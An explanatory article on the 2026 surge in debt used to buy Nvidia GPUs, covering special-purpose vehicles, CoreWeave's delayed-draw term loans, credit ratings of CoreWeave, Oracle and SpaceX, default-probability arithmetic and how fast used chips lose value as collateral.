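# How lenders finance purchases of Nvidia chips by CoreWeave, Oracle and SpaceX in the 2026 AI debt surge

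## The chain from lenders to Nvidia

Training and running large AI models takes graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor that comes mostly from one company, Nvidia. Many firms that need this computing power rent it from companies that own the chips, and in 2026 those owners borrowed heavily to buy more of them. The lenders expect to get their money back out of the rent. In June, strategists on Morgan Stanley's *Inside the AI Debt Surge* (2026), a podcast, counted close to $250 billion of AI-related debt issued since January and expected about $500 billion for the full year. Tech companies had already borrowed roughly that much by early October, according to an AFP report, The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). (These totals also cover buildings, power and the chips that the biggest companies buy for themselves, so lending against rented-out chips is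 only a part of them.)

Banks arrange many of the deals, and bond funds buy the publicly traded debt. Private credit firms such as Apollo and Blackstone are investment firms that lend directly, without a bank or a public bond sale in between. Eufinger and Sakasai, in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, describe a fast-growing pool of private credit that ties big tech companies to insurers and other nonbank lenders in ways largely absent before 2024. A single deal often involves several kinds of lender. When SpaceX agreed in October 2026 to lease about $40 billion of Nvidia chips and related equipment, Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs led the financing, and affiliates of BlackRock, KKR and Goldman's asset management arm committed money (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*).

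The borrowers, next in the chain, buy the chips and rent them out. Some are neoclouds, young companies such as CoreWeave or Nebius whose main business is renting out chips. Oracle and SpaceX do this too but also have other businesses.

Nvidia, the third link, sells the chips and doesn't have to wait for the rent, so its chip sales alone would make it the safest link in the chain. It still bears some of the risk because it has put $2 billion of equity into CoreWeave, holds shares in SpaceX, and in the summer of 2026 began to guarantee some of its buyers' obligations.

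The chain ends with the customers, which are AI labs, such as Anthropic, and the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta). CoreWeave rents chips to Meta. SpaceX has signed computing deals with Anthropic and Google worth a combined $75 billion, which the rating agency Moody's cited in its first assessment of SpaceX, according to Euronews (2026). Some companies have more than one role in the chain. Meta is CoreWeave's customer, but it also buys chips for itself and sold $30 billion of bonds in a single day in October 2025.

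Hyperscalers used to do very little of this borrowing. Until 2024, Eufinger and Sakasai write, their operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before it pays for equipment and buildings) comfortably covered both capital spending and payouts to shareholders. Epoch AI, a research institute, fitted trends to quarterly figures from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%. At those rates, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, calculated that the consensus estimate of $667 billion of capital spending in 2026 would use roughly 92% of operating cash flow, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. By mid-May the estimate had passed $690 billion, which Eufinger and Sakasai put at almost all of operating cash flow. Calcbench's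 *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) puts the five biggest spenders' combined operating cash flow at $602.8 billion in 2025, after average growth of 18.7% a year. One more year at that rate would bring it to about $715 billion, which is roughly consistent with Eufinger and Sakasai's figure. Morgan Stanley Research expects even more spending in 2026, nearly $800 billion according to E*TRADE, which would exceed that cash flow. The share varies widely by company, with Oracle's projected spending about twice its operating cash flow and Microsoft's still well below its own. The five largest companies made up part of the difference by cutting share buybacks, which fell from $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Much of the rest came from bonds, with hyperscalers' issuance rising from $20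 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025 and about $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026.

### A dollar's way out and back

In February 2026 a new company, VCI Asset Holdings 2, took on a $5.4 billion purchase of GPUs with a five-year lease to SpaceX. It is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only to own assets such as chips and borrow against them. According to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a short summary of the terms, lenders led by Apollo provided $3.5 billion of debt, and investors led by the venture firm Valor Equity Partners provided $1.9 billion of equity. Debt therefore funds about 65% of the purchase, and equity, which absorbs losses first, funds the other 35%.

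The SPV then pays the dollar to the equipment's manufacturer. If a server maker assembles the machines, it keeps its share and pays Nvidia for the chips. In the October lease, Apollo's entity will buy directly from Nvidia. Either way, Nvidia makes its sale years before anyone knows whether the rent will cover the loan.

The money takes more steps to return to the lenders. SpaceX runs some of its chips for Grok, its own AI model, and rents others to outside customers. If a customer has signed a take-or-pay contract, it pays SpaceX for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. SpaceX then pays rent to the SPV, which pays interest and principal to the lenders, and whatever remains goes to Valor's investors. The lease is "triple-net", meaning that SpaceX also pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes, so those costs don't reduce the rent before it reaches the lenders.

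The debt carries a fixed rate of 7.375% and is due in February 2031. If the SPV repays it in five equal yearly payments (the real schedule may differ), each payment is about $860 million, or 16 cents per dollar of chips. Over five years, the lenders would collect about 80 cents on the 65 cents they lent. Returning the 35 cents of equity without any profit would take another 7 cents a year. SpaceX would therefore have to pay about 23 cents a year in rent per dollar of chips, unless the used chips can be resold in 2031. Any resale value would reduce the rent that Valor's investors need, but it is the least certain number in this calculation.

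If the outside customer stops paying, SpaceX still owes the rent because it has guaranteed the lease. The lenders have recourse, meaning a claim on the parent company beyond the pledged assets. CoreWeave, by contrast, announced its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 as non-recourse. It is a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), which lenders agree in full at the start and pay out in parts as the borrower buys equipment. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and the customer contract but have no general claim on CoreWeave.

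A lender without recourse has to care a great deal about who the customer is. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that a good credit grade on chip debt can rest on the borrower's own standing, the contracts the chips will serve, or the supplier's credit. The VCI debt relies on the borrower, while CoreWeave's March loan relies on the contract. Some contracts end before the loan does. Another CoreWeave facility, DDTL 5.5, finances shorter contracts, and CoreWeave may re-lease the capacity when the first ones end. Its lenders therefore depend partly on a customer who hasn't signed yet, which may be why the agencies graded that loan lower.

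### How lenders price the risk

A bond pays a fixed amount, so its yield rises when its price falls. CoreWeave's 9.75% notes due in 2031, for example, had fallen to distressed prices by the second half of October. They pay $9.75 a year on each $100 of face value. A buyer who paid $79.25 would earn 12.3% a year in interest, plus a $20.75 gain if CoreWeave repaid the full $100 at maturity. Including that gain, the yield was about 15.97%, Burns (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*.

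None of this raises what CoreWeave pays on the notes it has already sold, but it could make refinancing them, or repaying them with new debt, more expensive. A loan fully repaid from the rent never needs refinancing. CoreWeave has to repay $2.75 billion of these notes in 2031, and if it has to borrow the money, it will pay the market interest rate at that time.

The spread is the gap between the interest rate a borrower pays and a benchmark rate, and it compensates lenders for the borrower's risk. Lenders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. CoreWeave pays 225 basis points over SOFR, the standard US overnight rate, on the floating-rate part of its March loan, and 450 on another secured loan, due in November 2031. The difference is $22.5 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing.

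A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and lower ratings are junk. Moody's equivalents of BBB+, BBB and BBB- are Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3. Many funds and insurers face limits on how much junk debt they may hold, so a borrower that drops below investment grade immediately loses some of its possible lenders.

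Ratings change a few times a year at most. The market's own opinion moves daily, and the place to read it is the credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its yearly price, again in basis points, converts into a rough probability. Someone who sells protection on $1 of debt collects the spread each year. If the borrower defaults, the seller pays the part of the dollar that creditors don't recover. The two sides balance when the spread equals the yearly chance of default times that loss, which gives

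yearly default rate ≈ CDS spread / (1 − recovery rate)

Under the customary assumption that creditors recover 40%, a spread of 261 basis points implies a default probability of 0.0261 / 0.60, or about 4.4% a year. The chance of no default in five years is then 0.956^5, or about 80%, so the market price implies roughly a 20% chance of default over that period.

The recovery rate is a conventional assumption, and changing it changes the implied chance of default. In May 2025 S&P estimated that holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes (those with no chips pledged behind them) would recover only about 25% in a default. At that rate, the same 261 basis points would imply a 3.5% chance of default a year and about 16% over five years. The implied chance is lower because lenders lose more in each default, so fewer defaults are needed to explain the price. The formula also tends to overstate the chance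 of default, since sellers of protection charge for bearing risk on top of their expected losses. It's better for comparing borrowers, or one borrower across time, than for forecasting.

### CoreWeave, Oracle and SpaceX

The three borrowers at the centre of the 2026 surge stand at quite different points on the rating scale.

| Company | Latest ratings found | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Fitch BBB+ (October 2026); Moody's Baa1, S&P BBB (June 2026) | Two to three notches above junk |
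| Oracle | Moody's Baa2 (November 2026); S&P BBB- (July 2026) | One to two notches above junk |
| CoreWeave | S&P B+ (spring 2026); Fitch BB- (May 2025) | Junk, three to four notches below BBB- |

SpaceX is a rocket and satellite company that took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. All three rating agencies rated it investment grade that month, each with a stable outlook, Reuters reported. Fitch kept its rating unchanged after the October lease, saying its forecast already included the computing capacity. *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the company had $89.9 billion of cash and short-term securities at the end of September, against $38 billion of debt, and that its quarterly AI revenue had risen from $0.8 billion to $7.6 billion in a year. The rating still depends on future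 growth, however. A single customer accounts for 35% of SpaceX's revenue, and S&P expects the company to burn cash until 2030 and its borrowings to reach $132 billion in 2028, according to a June article from Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Oracle, an old software company, now spends more cash on its cloud business than the whole company brings in. It owes about $125 billion. In July, S&P cut its rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). One more cut would make it junk on S&P's scale. Bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026). Koharki's *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) argued in September that even the lower rating was too lenient. Moody's rates Oracle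 one notch higher than S&P does. It affirmed its Baa2 rating on 2 November but kept a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

CoreWeave has no older business to fall back on. Its revenue grew 168% in a year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). AllMind's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed* reports that the company's debt, by S&P's measure, rose from $10.6 billion in 2024 to about $29.9 billion a year later, and that it spent some $7.2 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in. The positive outlook meant S&P was leaning towards an upgrade, presumably in part because customers had signed for $66.8 billion of future business. *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025)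 reports a rating one notch higher than S&P's. One reason Fitch gave is that CoreWeave commits to capital spending only after a customer has signed a contract.

In early December 2026 CoreWeave still had a junk credit rating. Yet one of its special-purpose vehicles had just borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at investment grade, pledging the chips that serve CoreWeave's contract with Meta, and investors had placed orders totaling more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The lenders would have charged far more if they had been relying on CoreWeave's promise to pay instead of Meta's.

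## 2023 to 2025: the first loans secured on chips

CoreWeave paid a far higher interest rate on its first loan of this kind. In July 2023 it arranged to borrow up to $2.3 billion to buy chips, and at the end of that year the rate on the money it had drawn averaged 14.12%. CoreWeave's revenue in 2022 had been $16 million, so its own promise to repay was worth little, and the lenders relied on the chips and the customers who would rent them.

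In August, CoreWeave (2023) announced that the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar Capital had led the loan, and that funds managed by BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle had also lent money. CoreWeave calls this loan DDTL 1.0. In May 2024 it agreed to a second, much larger loan, DDTL 2.0, for up to $7.6 billion. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 share sale sets out the main terms of both.

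### How a delayed-draw term loan works

CoreWeave usually starts by signing a customer to a take-or-pay contract for two to five years. It orders the chips at about the same time, so that it doesn't own machines nobody has agreed to rent. The customer typically pays part of the price up front, and these prepayments averaged 15% to 25% of total contract value across CoreWeave's active contracts. They help CoreWeave cover the part of the equipment's cost that the loan doesn't. The share that the loan does cover is called the advance rate.

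CoreWeave then puts the chips and the contract into an SPV. For DDTL 1.0, the SPV and borrower was CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II, a wholly owned subsidiary. The loan terms restrict it from taking on other debt, buying other businesses or having subsidiaries of its own. These limits are meant to keep other creditors from gaining a claim on the same chips.

The SPV pledges substantially all its assets to the lenders, and CoreWeave pledges its shares in the SPV. If the SPV defaults, the lenders can therefore take over the company that holds the chips and contracts, without pulling servers out of a data center and selling them. CoreWeave also guaranteed the whole debt in its *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023), signed the same day as the loan. These first lenders could therefore seek repayment from CoreWeave itself, a right that the lenders behind the March 2026 loan gave up.

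The SPV draws the loan in parts, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it can't use yet. CoreWeave pays its suppliers on delivery and starts billing the customer about three months later, once the equipment is installed. The SPV owed $1.4 billion at the end of 2023 and had drawn the full $2.3 billion by the end of 2024, when it still owed $2.0 billion. In DDTL 2.0, the lenders capped each draw at a percentage of the equipment's depreciated purchase price. Both that percentage and the interest rate depended on the customer's credit rating. CoreWeave paid 6 to 6.5 percentage points over SOFR on money borrowed for investment-grade customers and 13 points over SOFR for the others.

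Once the chips are running, the customer pays monthly, and the money passes through accounts that the lenders can monitor. U.S. Bank is the "depositary bank" for both early loans. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a later loan counts customers' payments under their service contracts as "Available Cash" and provides for a designated account of that name. Lenders call the order in which cash leaves such accounts a waterfall. In loans of this type, the cash usually goes first to fees and running costs, then to interest, then to principal, then to any top-up of the reserves, and the owner gets what remains. CoreWeave describes this remainder as excess cash "made available to us". DDTL 1.0 also requires the SPV to hold a minimum amount of cash or similar funds, at first set at 4% of the outstanding loan but no less than $19 million and no more than $56 million.

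According to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investment newsletter's article on CoreWeave, the later DDTL 4.0 has a "cash trap" that blocks the last step of the waterfall if there is a material breach of the customer contract. The SPV then keeps the cash that would otherwise go up to CoreWeave. This protects the lenders but deprives CoreWeave of cash when it may need it most.

Customers pay monthly, but the SPV repays principal quarterly. Each payment on DDTL 1.0 is the largest of these amounts:

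- a fixed installment;
- whatever it takes to bring the loan down to a level based on the cash still due under customer contracts;
- since January 2025, whatever it takes to bring the loan down to a level based on the depreciated purchase price of the chips and related equipment.

If a contract shrinks, the loan must shrink too. If the SPV sells chips that have no contract, the net proceeds go to the lenders. Problems with a major customer contract can also put the loan in default before the SPV has missed a payment. Any remaining principal is due on 28 March 2028.

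Prepayments shorten the period in which a customer's contract brings in cash to repay a loan. CoreWeave generally credits them against the final months' bills, so it collects no new cash in those months. On a four-year contract with a 20% prepayment and level bills, that would be the last nine and a half months. A lender relying on the contract needs to get its principal back before then, or make sure that somebody has set the money aside.

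CoreWeave also couldn't cheaply refinance DDTL 1.0 as lenders grew more comfortable with such loans. Repaying it in the first years would have meant owing the lenders 1% of the principal plus the present value of much of the interest they stood to lose. DDTL 1.0's interest rate was 9.62 points over SOFR. The rate on the $2.6 billion DDTL 3.0, which CoreWeave (2025) closed in July 2025 to serve OpenAI, was 4 points over SOFR. On $2.0 billion of debt, the difference is about $112 million a year.

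### xAI borrows without an outside customer

In June 2025 Morgan Stanley offered investors $5 billion of debt from xAI, which was not yet part of SpaceX. According to Amodeo and Wagner (2025), in *Musk’s xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*, the package combined two kinds of term loan with secured notes, and the money was for general corporate purposes. Some of it could go to Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, which had 200,000 GPUs training the company's own models. xAI's lenders depended on xAI itself or the cluster for repayment, whereas CoreWeave's lenders could rely on a customer such as Microsoft.

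McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, writes that the contract lets the lenders take over Colossus if xAI defaults and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back. The news report McNulty links to for the loan, published while the debt was still on offer, does not mention this right. The claim is still plausible, because secured lenders can normally seize what a borrower has pledged, and a running cluster may well bring in more from rent than from the sale of its used servers. The debt carried rates of up to 12.5% because investors wanted a high return for the risk.

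xAI's next large financing went through an SPV. For Colossus 2, its second big cluster, the plan was to raise about $7.5 billion of equity, up to $2 billion of it from Nvidia, and $12.5 billion of debt. The SPV would buy the GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. Apollo and another credit firm, Diameter, were on the debt side and Valor led the equity, so the plan closely resembles the VCI purchase that followed in February 2026. Debt made up 62.5% of the total. McNulty describes it as secured on the chips and not on xAI's wider balance sheet, in which case the lenders would depend heavily on what the chips could earn if xAI stopped paying rent.

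### Hyperion and borrowing off the balance sheet

A company can borrow through an SPV and still have the debt on its own books. CoreWeave wholly owns the SPVs behind its first two loans, so their debts count as its own. It told investors in 2025 that it had no off-balance-sheet financing.

Meta financed Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, differently, through a joint venture that owns the campus. In October 2025 funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. Investors lent about $27 billion for the deal by buying bonds that run until 2049. Meta rents the campus from the venture. Because Meta treats the venture in its accounts as a company it doesn't control, the $27 billion doesn't appear among Meta's own borrowings.

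The lease runs for only four years at first, with options to extend. A short lease reduces the liability Meta must record, but on its own it would give little security to holders of a bond with more than two decades to run. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. Bond investors therefore still rely largely on Meta's credit, although the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet.

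Hyperion became the model for companies that wanted outside investors to own the assets and carry the debt, but that model is harder to apply to chips. The venture financed buildings, power and cooling, which can stay useful for decades. A lender can reasonably expect another tenant to want those in 2040, but not a GPU bought in 2025.

### What a used chip is worth

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and call the yearly charge depreciation. In 2023 CoreWeave lengthened this period for its servers from five years to six. On $100 million of servers the change cuts the yearly charge from $20 million to $16.7 million and raises reported profit by the difference. CoreWeave's depreciation and amortization came to $863 million in 2024. If all of it had come from equipment on the six-year schedule, going back to five years would have added about $173 million,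 more than half of that year's operating profit of $324 million. (Some of the charge comes from other assets, so the true effect is smaller.)

A company's depreciation schedule doesn't change how much cash its chips bring in or what they would sell for, and lenders don't have to accept it. CoreWeave's May 2026 credit agreement, for example, includes its own spreadsheet of GPU depreciation. But using a six-year life means assuming the chips will still earn money in year six, and rental prices are one way to check that assumption.

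One index of rents for the H100, the Nvidia chip that filled many of the data centers built in 2023 and 2024, fell about 57% from late 2023 to October 2025, or roughly 35% a year. The owner's margin can fall faster than the rent, because power and data center space cost the same however little the chip earns. CoreWeave's direct costs of running its data centers were about 26% of revenue in 2024. At that ratio, a chip that earns $1 leaves 74 cents after running costs. If its rent falls 57%, it earns 43 cents and leaves 17 cents, a drop of 77% in the margin.

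I would not rely too heavily on the exact figure of 57%, because the fall is measured from a high point in late 2023, when H100s were unusually scarce.

The decline wasn't steady either. In May 2026 McNulty called the swings in H100 rents "wild" and pointed to an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis on a shortage of GPU rental capacity. In a shortage, owners can rent out even chips that newer models have outclassed.

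There is some evidence that older chips stay in use. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that it had placed its A100s, the generation before the H100, in new contracts after the first ones ended, and that it kept them busy. It didn't disclose the price, which a lender would most like to know. In August 2026 lenders also agreed to finance chips for about two years beyond the average customer contract, which suggests they didn't expect three-year-old chips to be worthless. The loan terms are evidence of what lenders believed, but weaker evidence of what the chips will fetch.

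Resale values are harder to establish than rents. Aircraft lenders can use certified appraisers, a global registry, standard maintenance logs and a resale market that goes back to the 1970s. For GPUs, McNulty finds little more than a rental index that the data firm Silicon Data launched in 2024 and a start-up, Ornn AI, that raised $5.7 million in October 2025 to build an exchange for contracts on GPU prices. Lenders therefore have few ways to check the value of their collateral or insure against a fall in it.

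### Why a cluster is worth less without its staff

A lender that seizes a cluster also needs people who can run it. McNulty's best evidence comes from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory another 72. Those 220 faults work out to about 9% of the chips a year, or around 50 a day in a cluster of 200,000. (A fault that interrupts a job doesn't always destroy the chip, so this is a measure of repair work more than of chips lost.)

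Thousands of chips often work on a single training job, and one bad chip can crash it. A chip may also return wrong answers without crashing, so a training run lasting days can finish normally but produce a damaged model. The operations team learns which racks overheat in summer, which cooling loops have been unreliable and when to move work off a machine that is starting to fail. McNulty argues that much of this knowledge is not written down, so it is lost when staff leave.

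A new tenant would pay less for a cluster that keeps failing, and might not rent it until the lenders had hired a competent operator. The lenders could instead sell the servers separately, but would lose the value of having them installed, connected and powered. Monitoring software reduces the problem, and another neocloud could presumably take over a standard cluster within weeks or months. Even so, the chips earn nothing while idle, and their price may be falling.

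### A loan against falling chip prices

Suppose an SPV buys $100 million of chips, borrowing $70 million at a 70% advance rate. It repays the principal evenly over 54 months, at about $1.3 million a month plus interest. After two years it has repaid $31.1 million and owes $38.9 million. The table compares the debt with the chips' market value at two rates of decline, and with their book value under six-year depreciation.

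| Time since purchase | Debt owed | Chips losing 35% a year | Chips losing 45% a year | Value in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $54.4m | $65.0m | $55.0m | $83.3m |
| 2 years | $38.9m | $42.3m | $30.3m | $66.7m |
| 3 years | $23.3m | $27.5m | $16.6m | $50.0m |
| 4 years | $7.8m | $17.9m | $9.2m | $33.3m |

If the chips lose 35% of their value each year, the lenders stay covered throughout, but narrowly. After two years their margin is $3.4 million, which would be wiped out if seizing and selling the chips cost more than 8% of the sale price. At 45% a year, they would be $8.6 million short after two years and would recover about 78 cents on each dollar still owed. They break even at two years if the chips lose about 37.6% a year, which is uncomfortably close to the fall in the H100 index.

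The lender's risk is greatest in the middle of the loan, because chips lose the most dollars of value early on while the borrower repays the same amount every month. If the chips lose 45% of their value a year, the debt exceeds their value by the most after about 27 months, when the gap is just under $9 million. By the fourth year, the chips are again worth more than the debt.

A test based on depreciated purchase price, like the one in DDTL 1.0, might not reveal this shortfall. If the lenders used a six-year schedule and let the SPV owe up to 70% of the depreciated value, the limit after two years would be $46.7 million. The SPV would pass with $38.9 million of debt even if its chips would sell for only $30.3 million. The test protects lenders only if the depreciated value falls about as fast as the chips' market price.

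### Repayment from the contract

Lenders would reply that they expected the customer contracts, not chip sales, to repay the loans. A CoreWeave customer's price is generally fixed for the whole term, so the customer still owes the agreed price if the market rent for an H100 halves.

The early figures support this. Committed contracts brought in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and most of that money came from customers with investment-grade ratings. The contracts lasted about four years on average, and CoreWeave expected to recover its equipment spending in about two and a half years, counting prepayments but not interest. From January 2026, DDTL 2.0 also requires the cash due under contracts to be at least 1.4 times the payments due on the debt. At exactly that ratio, customers' payments could fall 29% below plan before the SPV lacked the cash to pay its lenders. In the example, the figures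 in the market-value columns don't matter to the lenders if the customer pays in full for 54 months.

The chips matter to lenders as collateral when the customer doesn't pay, which is more likely when chips are cheap. If an AI company fails because demand for AI has slumped, the same slump will have lowered the value of the lenders' GPUs. Even a healthy customer has a reason to look for a way out of its contract if it is paying twice the market rent. A financially strong customer is therefore worth more to a lender than slightly more chips, and the wide gap in DDTL 2.0's interest rates suggests that its lenders agreed.

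The contract also depends on CoreWeave providing the working computers that customers pay for. If its staff left during a bankruptcy, service could deteriorate until a customer had grounds to stop paying, and the contract and the collateral would then lose value at the same time. Outsiders can't easily judge how far service would have to fall, because CoreWeave redacted the service levels that define a material breach from its filing, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*.

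The reply also covers only loans that end before the contracts do. CoreWeave's earlier DDTLs did, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), but DDTL 5.5 of August 2026 runs for about five years on contracts that average three. CoreWeave presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. If a five-year loan of $70 million on the same $100 million of chips were repaid evenly, $28 million would remain when a three-year contract ended. The chips would then be worth $27.5 million at the milder rate of decline and $16.6 million at the steeper one. The real loan may well be repaid faster in its early years, which would leave a smaller balance.

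## January to August 2026: loans priced on the customer's contract

Between March and August 2026, CoreWeave closed three chip-backed loans whose interest rates depended mainly on who had agreed to rent the chips. Lenders charged 2.25 percentage points over SOFR on the loan that relied on Meta, twice that on the loan whose customers had no investment-grade rating, and 5.5 points on the loan whose customer contracts would end, on average, about two years before the loan did. All three loans pay for GPU servers that CoreWeave's own staff will run, so differences in collateral probably explain little of the difference in rates.

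### DDTL 4.0 and Meta's promise to pay

CoreWeave signed DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan, on 30 March. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the loan mainly pays for the equipment needed to perform one customer contract. CoreWeave didn't name the customer, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies it as Meta and puts the value of the contracts behind the debt at $19 billion or more. Moody's rated the loan A3, one notch above its rating of SpaceX and seven notches above S&P's B+ rating of CoreWeave itself.

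The loan is almost entirely non-recourse. CoreWeave guarantees it only against specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers fraud and similar misconduct. From mid-2027, the SPV's cash after running costs must be at least 1.15 times the payments due on its debt (the debt service coverage ratio).

A rough estimate shows how much room the Meta contracts leave. CoreWeave's direct costs came to 34% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). If they take the same share of $19 billion, about $12.5 billion remains. Repaying $8.5 billion at 7%, with the average dollar outstanding for a little over three years, would cost about $10.4 billion including interest. The contracts would then cover the debt about 1.2 times, which is thin for a company with a junk rating but tolerable if the payments come from Meta. (Since $19 billion is a minimum, the real cushion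 may be larger.)

The lenders also reduced some smaller risks. The SPV must keep about three months of interest, principal and running costs in reserve, swap at least 95% of its expected floating-rate debt into a fixed rate, and hedge some of its power costs. The two main risks left for lenders are that CoreWeave doesn't deliver the computers and that Meta doesn't pay.

### DDTL 5.0 and the value of CoreWeave's guarantee

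In May CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion through DDTL 5.0 to serve two customers, which CoreWeave (2026) described only as large and "non-investment grade". The lenders got more protection than those behind DDTL 4.0. The parent company unconditionally guarantees the whole debt, and the coverage ratio must be at least 1.35, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the May loan. At that minimum, the SPV could still pay its lenders if its cash after running costs fell by up to 26%, compared with 13% at DDTL 4.0's minimum.

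Even so, the May lenders charged 4.5 points over SOFR, double the margin on the loan offered six weeks earlier. They evidently thought CoreWeave's guarantee was worth much less than Meta's contract. The rating agencies seem to have agreed, since Moody's rated DDTL 5.0 Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both junk ratings.

Some of the difference may come from how the banks sold the two loans. CoreWeave announced that Blackstone's credit and insurance arm anchored DDTL 4.0 and that other insurance investors joined. Insurers face limits on how much junk debt they can hold, so they have good reason to accept a lower rate on debt rated A3. The banks needed other buyers for DDTL 5.0, which was the first chip-backed DDTL they syndicated publicly, meaning they sold pieces of it to a broad group of investors who can trade them afterwards. Demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to cut the margin by half a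 point during the sale.

### DDTL 5.5 and shorter contracts

The next loan, the $2.6 billion DDTL 5.5, became more expensive for CoreWeave during the sale. Banks first offered it at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). That margin was about the same as DDTL 5.0's, although the new loan's contracts were shorter. Investors held out for 5.5 points and, reportedly, a price of 97 cents. If the loan is fully drawn, the change costs CoreWeave at least $26 million a year in extra interest and leaves it with $52 million less cash upfront.

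CoreWeave called the loan "meaningfully oversubscribed", but investors place their final orders at the improved terms, so even a loan that was hard to sell can end up oversubscribed.

The agencies gave DDTL 5.5 the same Ba2 and BB+ ratings as DDTL 5.0. If the ratings are right, the shorter contracts shouldn't have made the loan much riskier, so investors must also have been charging for something else. They may have had doubts about CoreWeave, which guarantees this loan too. Its shares were 52% below their highest close on the day it announced the deal. It's hard to tell how much of the extra point reflects renewal risk and how much reflects doubts about CoreWeave.

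The customer contracts may expire before CoreWeave finishes repaying DDTL 5.5, which is due in monthly installments from February 2027 to July 2031. If the contracts start at the end of 2026 and last three years, and the SPV repays equal amounts of principal each month, 19 of the 54 installments, or about $0.9 billion, will still be due when the contracts expire. CoreWeave would have to cover that amount by renewing the contracts, finding new customers or using its other income.

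CoreWeave also has to put more of its own money into equipment for weaker or shorter contracts. Lenders finance up to 90% of the equipment's cost under DDTL 4.0 but only 70% under DDTL 5.5, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If CoreWeave draws both loans in full at those rates, it has to provide about $0.9 billion alongside the $8.5 billion from DDTL 4.0 and about $1.1 billion alongside the $2.6 billion from DDTL 5.5. Some of that money can come from customers' prepayments and some from shareholders. In January, CoreWeave sold $2 billion of new shares in a private placement.

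### What CoreWeave pays, loan by loan

A loan's margin over SOFR understates its cost because it leaves out fees and any discount on the price. The effective rate spreads these over the life of the loan and adds them to the interest. CoreWeave's quarterly reports give an effective rate for each of its debts, and *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists those from the report for the third quarter of 2026. The rates it lists for DDTL 1.0 and DDTL 4.0 match those in CoreWeave's first-quarter filing, which is also the source of the DDTL 3.0 figure.

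| Debt | Agreed | Customers behind it | Parent guarantee | Margin over SOFR | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | CoreWeave's early customers | Full | 9.62 points | 15% |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | OpenAI | Partial | 4.00 points | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | Meta | "Bad acts" only | 2.25 points (floating part) | 7% |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | Two without an investment-grade rating | Full | 4.50 points | 9% |
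| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | AI, finance and technology companies | Full | 5.50 points | 11% |
| Senior unsecured notes | Various dates | None pledged | CoreWeave is the borrower | Fixed rate | 9–10% |

DDTL 5.5's effective rate is two percentage points higher than DDTL 5.0's, but its margin is only one point wider. The discount probably accounts for most of the other point. If lenders pay 97 cents for each dollar of debt and CoreWeave repays the full dollar after an average of just under three years, the three-cent difference adds about one percentage point a year.

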